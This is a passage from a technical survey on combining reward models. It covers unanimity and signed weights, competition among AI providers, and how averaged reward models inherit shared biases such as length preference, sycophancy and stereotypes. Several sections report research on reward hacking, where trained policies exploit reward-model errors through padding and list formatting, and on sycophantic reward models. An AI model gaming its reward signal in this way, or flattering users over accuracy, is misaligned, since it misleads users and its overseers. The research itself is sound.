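Reward models can agree spuriously too. Suppose a user asks about a medicine and one answer contains a vague sentence about doses. A helpfulness model might score the answer highly because it treats the sentence as a specific recommendation, and a harmlessness model because it treats the sentence as a refusal to recommend anything. At least one model is wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that the answer is good. The running example differs slightly because both models score the padded answer higher for the same bad reason.

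The case for obeying unanimity is strongest when the list of objectives is complete and each one measures what it should. If one answer is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, it is hard to see what could make it worse. With trained reward models, neither condition is safe to assume, but a developer who reverses their shared ranking needs to know why they agree. Suppose the extra length in the running example was useful detail, worth one point per hundred words. The true value of an answer would then be $q + \ell$, which is $r_2$, and the longer answer would be better by 5 to 4. The weights (−1, 2) would still rank the short answer first, reversing a correct judgement.

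### How fitting a reward model can break unanimity

Negative weights can also arise without anyone choosing them. Ge and colleagues study this in a model they call linear social choice. Each candidate is a prompt with a response, represented by a list of features $x$. Each voter has a vector $v$ and prefers the candidate with the larger $v \cdot x$. The developer sees only the voters' comparisons and fits a single reward $\theta \cdot x$ to them by minimizing a loss. Ge and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, unanimity can fail under any loss that is convex and never decreases as the rejected candidate's reward rises relative to the chosen candidate's. The Bradley-Terry loss is one such loss.

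Their example has three candidates, $a$ at (2, 1), $b$ at (1, 1) and $c$ at (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters have the vector (1, 1) and rank $a$ over $b$ over $c$. The remaining third have (−1, 0) and rank the candidates in the opposite order, so every pair splits two to one. Comparisons don't record how strongly voters feel, so the best fit gives the steps from $c$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $a$ the same gain in reward. The first step is (1, 1) and gains $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, while the second is (1, 0) and gains $\theta_1$, so the gains are equal only if $\theta_2 = 0$. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gain $t$ from each step solves $\sigma(t) + \sigma(2t) = 4/3$, which gives $t \approx 0.47$.

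The fitted direction is therefore (1, 0), which weights the minority's vector by −1 and the majority's by zero. Now we add a candidate $c'$ at $(-\delta, 2\delta)$, where $\delta$ is small.

| Candidate | Position | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$ | $(-\delta, 2\delta)$ | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | about $-0.47\,\delta$ |

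Every voter prefers $c'$ to $c$, but the fitted reward ranks $c'$ lower. The new candidate also changes the data, so Ge and colleagues place near-copies beside $a$ and $b$ as well. Each original comparison then appears four times, and the fit approaches the old one as $\delta$ shrinks. (The proof as printed contains an incorrect vector for one group of voters. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point this out and note that the result survives the correction.)

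The mistake barely changes the loss. The rewards of $c$ and $c'$ are almost equal under any moderate $\theta$, so their comparison adds about $\log 2$ to the loss whichever of them is ahead. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the situation to a limited budget. When voters disagree, large rewards make the loss on the losing side's comparisons very high. This keeps $\theta$ small, and the fit uses that limited size for comparisons that are common or that involve very different responses.

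The restriction to linear rewards matters here. Ge and colleagues note that a Bradley-Terry fit that could give every candidate its own score would rank candidates by Borda count, a classical voting rule that satisfies unanimity.

### Richer rewards and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem persists with more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree. In their example, two thirds of the voters care only about the first feature and have the vector (1, 0), while one third care only about the second and have the vector (0, 1). Every voter prefers the candidate at $(\delta, \delta)$ to the one at the origin, but the two groups disagree about every other pair of candidates.

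For a polynomial of degree $d$, the remaining candidates lie on $d$ parallel lines, with $d+1$ candidates on each, at points where the best possible rewards equal $-x-y$. A polynomial of degree $d$ along a line is fixed by its values at $d+1$ points, so the best fit must equal $-x-y$ on every line. The candidate at the origin then forces the fit to equal $-x-y$ everywhere. This fit gives both groups of voters a weight of −1 and ranks $(\delta, \delta)$ below the origin. Eight candidates are enough to produce this result with quadratic rewards, and 14 with cubic ones.

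Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. These results show that using a somewhat larger model isn't enough to guarantee unanimity. They rely on constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often unanimity fails in ordinary training.

Changing the data works better, at least in theory. The previous section mentioned that unanimity returns when comparisons point uniformly in all directions and have equal length. For the Bradley-Terry loss, a short calculation shows why. The loss on a comparison with reward difference $z$ in favour of the chosen response is

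$$\log(1+e^{-z}) = -\frac{z}{2} + \log\!\left(2\cosh\frac{z}{2}\right).$$

The last term is the same for $z$ and $-z$, so it doesn't depend on which response won. Averaged over all directions, it depends only on the length of $\theta$. The direction of the fit therefore comes entirely from the first term, which pulls $\theta$ towards each voter's vector with equal force. The result points along

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

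a sum with only positive weights, and such a sum obeys unanimity. In Ge and colleagues' example, uniform data would turn the fitted direction from (1, 0) to roughly (0.14, 0.47), which ranks $c'$ above $c$.

Real comparisons are far from uniform, because they come from the responses a language model tends to write. Hollender and Kraiczy see their result as a reason to study how developers select and reweight comparisons. They also argue that unanimity matters more when the voters are a few written principles than when they are many human raters, because large groups rarely agree unanimously.

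### Enforcing unanimity

A developer can also impose unanimity directly. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that builds a ranking from the top down. At each position, it considers the candidates that some linear reward could place next without changing the ranking so far or violating unanimity, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests against other candidates. The rule always obeys unanimity, and it follows the full majority ranking whenever a linear reward can reproduce it. It assumes that a linear reward can produce each voter's own ranking, which guarantees that a suitable ranking exists.

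Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and add a correction $\varepsilon_c$ to each candidate $c$'s linear reward. They look for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, since majority preferences can form a cycle that no reward can fully satisfy. With three candidates at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, for example, a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings. Ranking the middle candidate first and the one at 2 second takes a correction of just over 1.

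Such corrections exist only for candidates in the training data, so they don't help with new responses. To handle new responses, Nasipuri and colleagues use a second method that also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and then deploy the linear part alone. On a dataset with separate labels for each annotator, this method had 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit. That figure combines unanimity with majority preferences, so the improvement in unanimity alone could be larger or smaller.

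All of these methods treat a unanimous ranking as correct, so they would preserve the mistaken ranking of the padded answer in the running example just as strictly as a correct one.

### When the objectives belong to competitors

Non-negative weights have a different justification when each objective belongs to someone who acts on it. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a user who must choose an action $a$ without knowing a relevant fact $y$. Several AI providers have information about $y$, and each provider $i$ has its own utility $U_i(a,y)$, which depends on the user's action and on $y$. In one version of the game, each provider commits to a model, and the user evaluates all the models and picks the one that serves her best.

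The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's utility $u$. For some weights $w_i \ge 0$ that sum to one and some constant $c$,

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } a \text{ and } y.$$

Their example is a doctor who consults models made by drug companies. Suppose four companies all want patients to get well, but each also gains 0.4 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. If the doctor always prescribes exactly one of the four drugs, the average of the companies' utilities is $u + 0.1$. The extra 0.1 is constant, so $\varepsilon$ is zero even though no single company is aligned with the doctor. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average exceeds $u$ by 0.1 only when the doctor prescribes a drug. The best constant offset is then 0.05, which leaves $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

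Collina and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own model, the user is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse off than with a perfectly aligned provider. For the doctor who can prescribe nothing, the loss is at most 0.1.

The proof starts by supposing that the user gets less than $u^*$, her expected utility with an aligned provider. Any of the providers could then win her over by offering the model an aligned provider would offer. Since none of them does so in equilibrium, none can gain from it:

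$$E_{\text{aligned}}[U_i] \le E_{\text{eq}}[U_i] \quad\text{for every } i.$$

Multiplying each inequality by $w_i$ and adding them up gives

$$\sum_i w_i E_{\text{aligned}}[U_i] \le \sum_i w_i E_{\text{eq}}[U_i].$$

By the main assumption, the left side is at least $u^* - c - \varepsilon$, and the right side is at most $E_{\text{eq}}[u] - c + \varepsilon$. Rearranging gives $E_{\text{eq}}[u] \ge u^* - 2\varepsilon$.

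A negative weight would break the proof at the multiplication step. If $w_j < 0$, the inequality for provider $j$ becomes $w_j E_{\text{aligned}}[U_j] \ge w_j E_{\text{eq}}[U_j]$, which runs in the opposite direction from the others, so adding the inequalities no longer proves the result. However, Collina and colleagues note that the result would hold unchanged if the weights had a different total.

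With negative weights, the conclusion can be false, in addition to the proof failing. Suppose a user has to guess the result of a coin toss and gets 1 if she is right, and the only provider gets 1 if she is wrong. Her utility is one minus the provider's, so a weight of −1 matches it with $\varepsilon = 0$. But the provider will tell her nothing, so she will be right half the time, whereas an aligned provider would have told her the answer. A developer can subtract a reward model's score because the model is a fixed function that doesn't respond to its weight, but a provider with opposed interests can choose to withhold information.

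The theorem assumes an idealized market in which the user knows how well each model would serve her on average, and the providers care about her actions rather than about winning customers. If she consults all the models at once, the proof also requires that she behave the same way whichever provider switches to the aligned model. Collina and colleagues' fits to survey answers and ratings lend some support to the assumption about averages, but they don't test how real companies behave.

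A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the model to many users. If providers can offer each user a different model, a similar guarantee holds for every user, under a condition that again requires non-negative weights. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail. In the paper's counterexample, two providers know a number that two users want to guess, and users who don't know it are better off abstaining. One provider would like Ann to guess correctly, but cares more that Bob abstains. The other has the same preferences with Ann and Bob swapped. Neither provider can reveal the number to one user without revealing it to both, so neither reveals it, and both users abstain. With personalized models, each provider could inform only the user it wants to help, and both users would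 learn the number.

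## How a weighted average inherits the biases of its parts

In the running example, $r_1 = q + 2\ell$ rises by two points when an answer gets a hundred words longer without getting better, and $r_2 = q + \ell$ rises by one. These are the two models' length biases. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, the length bias of the combined reward lies between one and two.

### The bias interval

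The same limit applies to any bias that a developer can measure as an average difference in score. Take pairs of responses that ought to score equally but differ in one feature, such as length or the gender of a pronoun. Let $B(r)$ be the average lead that reward model $r$ gives to the response with the feature. Averages of weighted sums are weighted sums of averages, so for any weights

$$B\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\, B(r_i),$$

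and for weights on the simplex

$$\min_i B(r_i) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\, B(r_i) \;\le\; \max_i B(r_i).$$

A convex combination can therefore have zero bias only if zero lies between the smallest and largest biases of its parts. If one model has a length bias of 2 and another has a bias of −1, weights of one third and two thirds cancel them exactly. If the biases are 2 and 1, the combination is least biased when all the weight is on the second model. After ideal training with $\beta = 1$, every additional hundred words then still makes an answer $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely relative to an equally good answer. With all the weight on the first model, $r_1$, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

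Letting the weights sum to something other than one doesn't help, because it rescales the rewards for length and quality alike. If $r_i = a_i q + b_i \ell$ with every $a_i$ positive, the price of length in units of quality is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i a_i},$$

which is a weighted average of the individual prices $b_i/a_i$, with weights proportional to $w_i a_i$. It stays within their range for any non-negative weights that aren't all zero.

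Published audits often report how often a reward model prefers the biased response, but the interval doesn't apply to these rates. Suppose two models compare the same three pairs, and their leads for the biased response are (1, 1, −3) and (1, −3, 1). Each model prefers the biased response in two pairs out of three. The leads of their average are (1, −1, −1), so it prefers the biased response only once. If all the signs were reversed, each model would prefer the biased response once and their average would prefer it twice. The two models' preferences alone determine the average's preference only on the first pair, where they agree.

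### Minimum, median and other rules

Some developers use a more cautious rule than the average, such as scoring each response by its lowest score from any model. This protects against a single model with an inflated score, but not against a bias that all the models share. Suppose every model scores $A$ at least as high as $B$, and let $j$ be the model with the lowest score for $A$. Then

$$\min_i r_i(A) = r_j(A) \ge r_j(B) \ge \min_i r_i(B).$$

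In the running example, the minimum is 4 for the short answer and 5 for the padded one, so the padded answer still ranks higher. The median and the maximum behave the same way, as does any rule whose result never falls when a score rises.

Unlike a weighted average, a rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement can rank a response below another that no model scored higher. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested a rule that takes the mean of the scores minus their standard deviation. Suppose four of five models score two responses 1 each, while the fifth gives the first response 1 and the second 6. The first response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so its total is 1. The second has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so its total is 0 and it loses.

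For two models, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives the minimum again. Subtracting three gives −1 times the higher score plus 2 times the lower. In the running example, $r_1$ has the larger length bias and is never below $r_2$, so this is the signed combination (−1, 2), which recovers true quality. If both models had the same length bias, longer answers would cause no extra disagreement, and the penalty would not change the bias.

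### Errors that averaging removes

Averaging is much better at removing errors that differ from model to model. Write each score as

$$r_i = q + b + e_i,$$

where $b$ is an error common to all the models and $e_i$ is model $i$'s own error, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $k$ models is $q + b + \bar e$. If the errors $e_i$ are independent, $\bar e$ has variance $\sigma^2/k$ and fades as $k$ grows, while $b$ stays the same.

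Collina and colleagues use this effect to explain how a user's utility could end up close to a weighted average of the providers' utilities, as their theorem about competition requires. They assume that each provider aims for the user's utility $u(a,y)$ and misses at random. The utilities $U_i(a,y)$ are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and equal $u(a,y)$ on average. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of bounded independent quantities can stray, then gives for a single action $a$ and state $y$

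$$P\big(|\bar U(a,y) - u(a,y)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $|A|$ actions and $|Y|$ states, the chance of a miss on at least one pair is at most $|A||Y|$ times as large. Requiring this to be below $\delta$ and solving for $k$ gives

$$k > \frac{\ln(2|A||Y|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 action-state pairs, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is $\ln(40{,}000)/0.02 \approx 529.8$, so 530 models are enough. Ten times as many pairs would require only 645 models, but halving $\varepsilon$ would require about 2,120.

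The assumption that the models are right on average matters most. If their average is $u + b$ instead, the same proof shows that the mean of 530 models is probably within 0.1 of $u + b$, and adding more models makes a biased result more certain.

Collina and colleagues' own experiments suggest that this assumption often fails. They created 100 artificial raters by rephrasing a single prompt, had them rate films, and compared the results with average human ratings. The simple average of the raters was further from the human ratings than the best individual rater was. Convex weights fitted to the human ratings had a squared error 71% below that of the best rater, and non-negative weights that could sum to any value did slightly better, at 75%. Unlike equal weights, the fitted weights could exploit differences between the raters, but fitting them requires human ratings.

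### From the average score to the trained model

A biased average matters because developers train models on it. Suppose we draw $k$ reward models at random from all those that a training procedure might produce, average them, and find the policy that is optimal for that average under a KL penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as $k$ grows, the true reward of this policy approaches that of the policy trained on the procedure's expected reward, and the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. The ensemble therefore approaches ideal training if the expected reward equals the true reward, but if the procedure has a systematic bias, it approaches the policy that is optimal for the biased reward.

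The rate may be worse in practice than it sounds, because the proof multiplies the error in the reward by a constant that can be as large as $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest absolute reward. With $M = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, this worst-case bound is about 22,000. The paper doesn't test ensembles experimentally.

Real reward models fall between the extremes of independent and identical errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the case where each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the average error is then

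$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right),$$

which approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. The ensemble is worth as much as $k/(1 + (k-1)\rho)$ independent models. In their tests of real reward models, four models were worth about 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 1.8.

That figure may be too pessimistic. Afrin and Shihab had no true quality scores for this test, so they measured errors against a reward model outside the ensemble. When that reference model is wrong, all the models in the ensemble appear to be wrong together, which raises the measured correlation.

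Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates makes the remaining error worse, because it tends to select responses that the ensemble overrates. If the error in the averaged score is normally distributed with variance $v$, the largest of $K$ independent errors is about $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ for large $K$. Afrin and Shihab ran a test with known answers, in which five reward models chose among 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem. At least one attempt was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the plain average chose a correct one for only 10%. Averaging all five models still beat using a single model by 2.8 percentage points, and the winning score overstated quality by less. None of the other rules they tried, including the minimum and weights fitted on the simplex, chose clearly better answers than the plain average.

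A developer can't find a shared error from the models' scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary function to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. In the running example, suppose again that length is useful detail worth one point per hundred words. True quality is then $q' = q + \ell$, and the same two models are $r_1 = q' + \ell$ and $r_2 = q'$. Their length biases change from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0, but their scores stay the same. The developer can see from the models' disagreement that they treat length differently, but needs outside evidence, such as human judgements or a test with known answers, to work out how biased each one is.

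### Values inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's biases come from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and the others on Meta's Llama models. They had each reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead.

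Christian and colleagues summarized the scores using a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On questions that called for something good, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions that called for something bad. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is usually considered a moderate effect.

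For positive questions, the Llama-based models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The negative questions clearly confirmed only the difference for care.

The same difference appears before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the difference both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only been through pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

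They also compared the language models directly. To do this, they rearranged the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty to give the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

With Gemma as the reference and Llama as the trained model, this gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios that hardly affect behaviour, so Christian and colleagues multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol, was "Love". They repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

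Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data overrides these starting points by training their own reward models from a Gemma and a Llama model with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to largely remove the gap.

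Even after training on 100,000 comparisons, reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, differed from both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based ones. The gap between a published pair of Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models also remained large after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

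Differences like these can cancel in an average. If one model overrates agency as much as another underrates it, equal weights give a bias of zero. But the study measured how the two families differ from each other, not how far either is from a correct balance. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. If a good reward model should value the two equally, both families probably lean towards communion, and an average of them would still lean that way, by an amount between the two. Averaging would also keep any preference for long answers that both families shared.

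(One-word answers are a narrow test. They allow an exhaustive search, but a preference for the word "freedom" may have little influence on how a reward model scores a page of advice.)

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers tried to average out reward models' mistakes before they traced biases to particular base models. In the 2023 study, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the selection and order of the training text. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

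All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more on the outputs of a language model that had been trained to score highly on one of them. They disagreed most when their pretraining seeds differed. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore compared ensembles of five models pretrained with different seeds to ensembles of five that shared a pretraining seed.

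In one test, the largest of these reward models, alone or in ensembles, picked the best of several summaries of online posts. A still larger reward model then compared each chosen summary with one from the language model before alignment. Summaries chosen by the ensemble with different pretraining won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% on average for a single reward model. Combining the ensemble's scores by the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation gave similar results.

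The ensembles didn't fix errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so there was no overall preference for lists that the reward models could have copied. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way once the assistant's answers moved away from the training data.

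Training for general quality doubled the length of summaries and the amount of text they copied from the original post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter, because a short summary without numbers contains fewer claims that could be wrong. In both cases, the ensemble shifted the summaries in the same direction as its members did.

Changing the seed adds limited variety because these models all had the same design and learned from the same text collection and preference data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) varied even less, attaching ten separate scoring layers to a single Gemma model and training them on the same comparisons. The variance between their scores for the same response still ranged from 3 to 14. Averaging reduces this variation, but some of it was probably harmless, because the models' scores could differ by a constant for each prompt and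 still produce the same rankings.

Using models from different companies should help more, but perhaps not as much as one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models agreed more often when they shared a developer or base design, and when they were individually more accurate. A developer who picks the most accurate models for an ensemble may therefore also be picking models that make similar mistakes.

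### Biases in current reward models

Audits from 2026 help show which biases an average would inherit. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of which were at or near the top of a leading benchmark. All five scored answers lower when they began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", even when the answer was wrong and the doubt was justified. Adding such a phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average.

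All five were also sycophantic, favouring agreement with the user over accuracy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer correctly by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the model, they sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Three of the five came from the same developer and training procedure, so finding the bias in all five is weaker evidence that it is universal than finding it in five unrelated models would be.

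*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured average scores, which are closer to the quantity $B$. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, it compared 64 responses that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the rates were similar for several types of reward model. Averaging the models could help only if they fail on different prompts, so that a model that favours the correction can outweigh one that favours agreement. The similar overall rates don't show whether the models fail on the same prompts.

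Length bias varies more between models. Fein and colleagues had the reward models compare an incorrect answer to a mathematics problem with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length. An average of an older and a newer model could therefore have almost no length bias on this test.

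The same models give different results on other data. On a broad benchmark, the correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models. Both correlations are positive, so an average might still favour long answers there. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that part of such a correlation may be justified, because longer answers can contain more information. It also notes that in reward models without a length correction, the relation between reward and length flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, so a single number of points per hundred words, as in the running example, is a simplification. Each choice of responses and lengths has its own bias interval, which may include zero for some choices and exclude it for others.

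Social biases show the same mixture of shared and opposing errors. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models a short context with two continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none significantly preferred its opposite. The results for profession stereotypes were the same. For race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven preferred its opposite.

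They also tested sentences that differed only in whether a person was "he", "she" or "they". Six of the 16 models leaned towards the male version, four leaned towards the female version, and six showed no clear preference. An average of the models could cancel these preferences and those about race. For the gender stereotypes, an average with non-negative weights could at best avoid the bias by giving weight only to the four models without a significant preference.

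Even opposite preferences cancel only if they are the same size, and these models' raw scores have very different scales. In the pronoun test, the average absolute difference between the scores of the male and female versions was 27 points for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. ArmoRM-8B would have almost no influence in an unscaled average of the two. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore compared models by how often they preferred each version. This avoids the problem of scale, but for the reason given earlier, one can't predict exactly from these rates what an average would prefer.

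A single model can also have an overall bias score of zero because its biases cancel out. Skywork-8B preferred the stereotypical continuation in 64% of the gender pairs and 58% of the profession pairs, but preferred the opposite in 57% of the race pairs and 60% of the religion pairs. Across all four types, it preferred the stereotype about half the time. If a developer chose weights to bring only the overall score to zero, the combined reward could have the same pattern. The remedy is to measure each bias separately, but each additional bias is another condition that the same weights have to satisfy.

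Adding a model with the opposite bias can also introduce new errors. Of the highly ranked reward models, only the three that avoided stereotypes most strongly failed to prefer a stereotypical but coherent continuation to an irrelevant one. One of them, InternLM2-7B, chose the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, the model strongly preferred the coherent sentence, but it also began to prefer stereotypes overall. A developer who had included it to offset other models' stereotypes would then have made the average more stereotypical.

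## What signed weights gain and cost: theory and direct comparisons

In the running example, both reward models favour longer answers, so every combination with non-negative weights does too. The weights (−1, 2) remove this bias exactly. But length bias is the models' only error in this example. Real reward models also make errors that vary from one response to the next, and signed weights can amplify those errors.

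### How cancelling a bias adds noise

Suppose each score also contains a random error:

$$r_1 = q + 2\ell + e_1, \qquad r_2 = q + \ell + e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and both have variance $\sigma^2$. A weight multiplies the variance of an error by the square of the weight. Equal weights of one half therefore give a noise variance of $(0.25 + 0.25)\,\sigma^2 = 0.5\sigma^2$, while the weights (−1, 2) give $(1 + 4)\,\sigma^2 = 5\sigma^2$, which is ten times as much.

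The table shows how this affects two comparisons if the errors are normally distributed with $\sigma = 1$. The first is between the short and the padded answer, and the second is between two answers of equal length whose quality also differs by one point.

| Weights | Length bias | Noise variance | Short answer beats padded | Better answer wins at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 84% |
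| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 24% | 76% |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | 62% | 62% |

The signed weights do far better on the padded answer and clearly worse when length plays no role. If most candidate responses had about the same length, a developer would be better off with the plain average.

To find the best compromise, give $r_1$ the weight $w$ and $r_2$ the weight $1-w$. The total is then $q$ plus an error of $(1+w)\,\ell + w e_1 + (1-w)\, e_2$. If length has variance $s^2$ across responses and is unrelated to quality, the variance of this error is

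$$(1+w)^2 s^2 + \big(w^2 + (1-w)^2\big)\,\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2 - s^2}{s^2 + 2\sigma^2}.$$

The best weight on $r_1$ is therefore negative only when $s^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2$, that is, when differences in length affect $r_2$ more than noise does. Even then, the best weights correct only part of the bias. With $s^2 = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the best weights, (−0.5, 1.5), give an error variance of 3.5. Both the full correction (−1, 2) and $r_2$ alone give 5, and equal weights give 9.5.

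The cost rises steeply when the models have similar biases. If an extra hundred words adds $b_1$ points to one score and $b_2$ to the other, the weights that sum to one and cancel the bias are $-b_2/(b_1-b_2)$ and $b_1/(b_1-b_2)$. They give a noise variance of

$$\frac{b_1^2 + b_2^2}{(b_1 - b_2)^2}\,\sigma^2.$$

Canceling length biases of 2 and 1.9 requires weights of −19 and 20, which give a noise variance of $761\sigma^2$. Weights this large also magnify errors in measuring the biases. If the second bias is really 2, the same weights leave a length bias of $-19 \times 2 + 20 \times 2 = 2$, the same as either model alone. When the two models have exactly the same bias and respond equally to quality, any weights that cancel length also cancel quality.

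Correlation between the errors makes signed weights less costly. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the noise variance for any weights is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho\,\big(\textstyle\sum_i w_i\big)^2 + (1-\rho)\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2\Big).$$

Weights that sum to one leave the noise shared by the models unchanged and amplify only the noise that differs between them. At the correlation of roughly 0.56 that Afrin and Shihab's tests implied, the weights (−1, 2) give a noise variance of $2.76\sigma^2$ and equal weights give $0.78\sigma^2$, a ratio of about 3.5 instead of the 10 for uncorrelated noise.

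When weights are nonnegative and sum to one, the combined error never has a larger standard deviation than the noisiest model's error, regardless of how the errors are correlated, but with signed weights this limit no longer holds. The difference matters most when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many responses, because that response's score then overstates its quality roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the error. Increasing the variance tenfold therefore increases the overstatement by a factor of about 3.2.

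### Four decades of combining forecasts

Economists faced the same choice of constraints when they began to combine forecasts of prices and output. They commonly took a weighted average, with weights that summed to one. Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, compared this with two regressions that left the weights free, one with an added constant. Using forecasts of quarterly hog prices, they concluded that free weights with a constant worked best, both on the data used for fitting and on later data. Only the result on later data is a real test, because least squares with fewer restrictions can never do worse on the fitting data.

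The regression's constant corrects any average error in the combined forecast. If every forecaster predicts prices that are three dollars too high, the regression subtracts three dollars without needing negative weights. Adding a constant to every score doesn't help reward models, because it cancels when two responses are compared. The biases that cause trouble in reward models vary with a feature of the response, such as extra points for every hundred words.

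The sum of the weights also matters more in forecasting than in ranking. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, write the error of a combined forecast without a constant as

$$\hat y - y = y\,\Big(\sum_i w_i - 1\Big) + \sum_i w_i \varepsilon_i,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error of forecast $i$. If the weights sum to 0.9, the forecast is too low by a tenth of the outcome, even when every individual forecast is perfect. A reward with weights that sum to 0.9 would rank responses in the same order as before.

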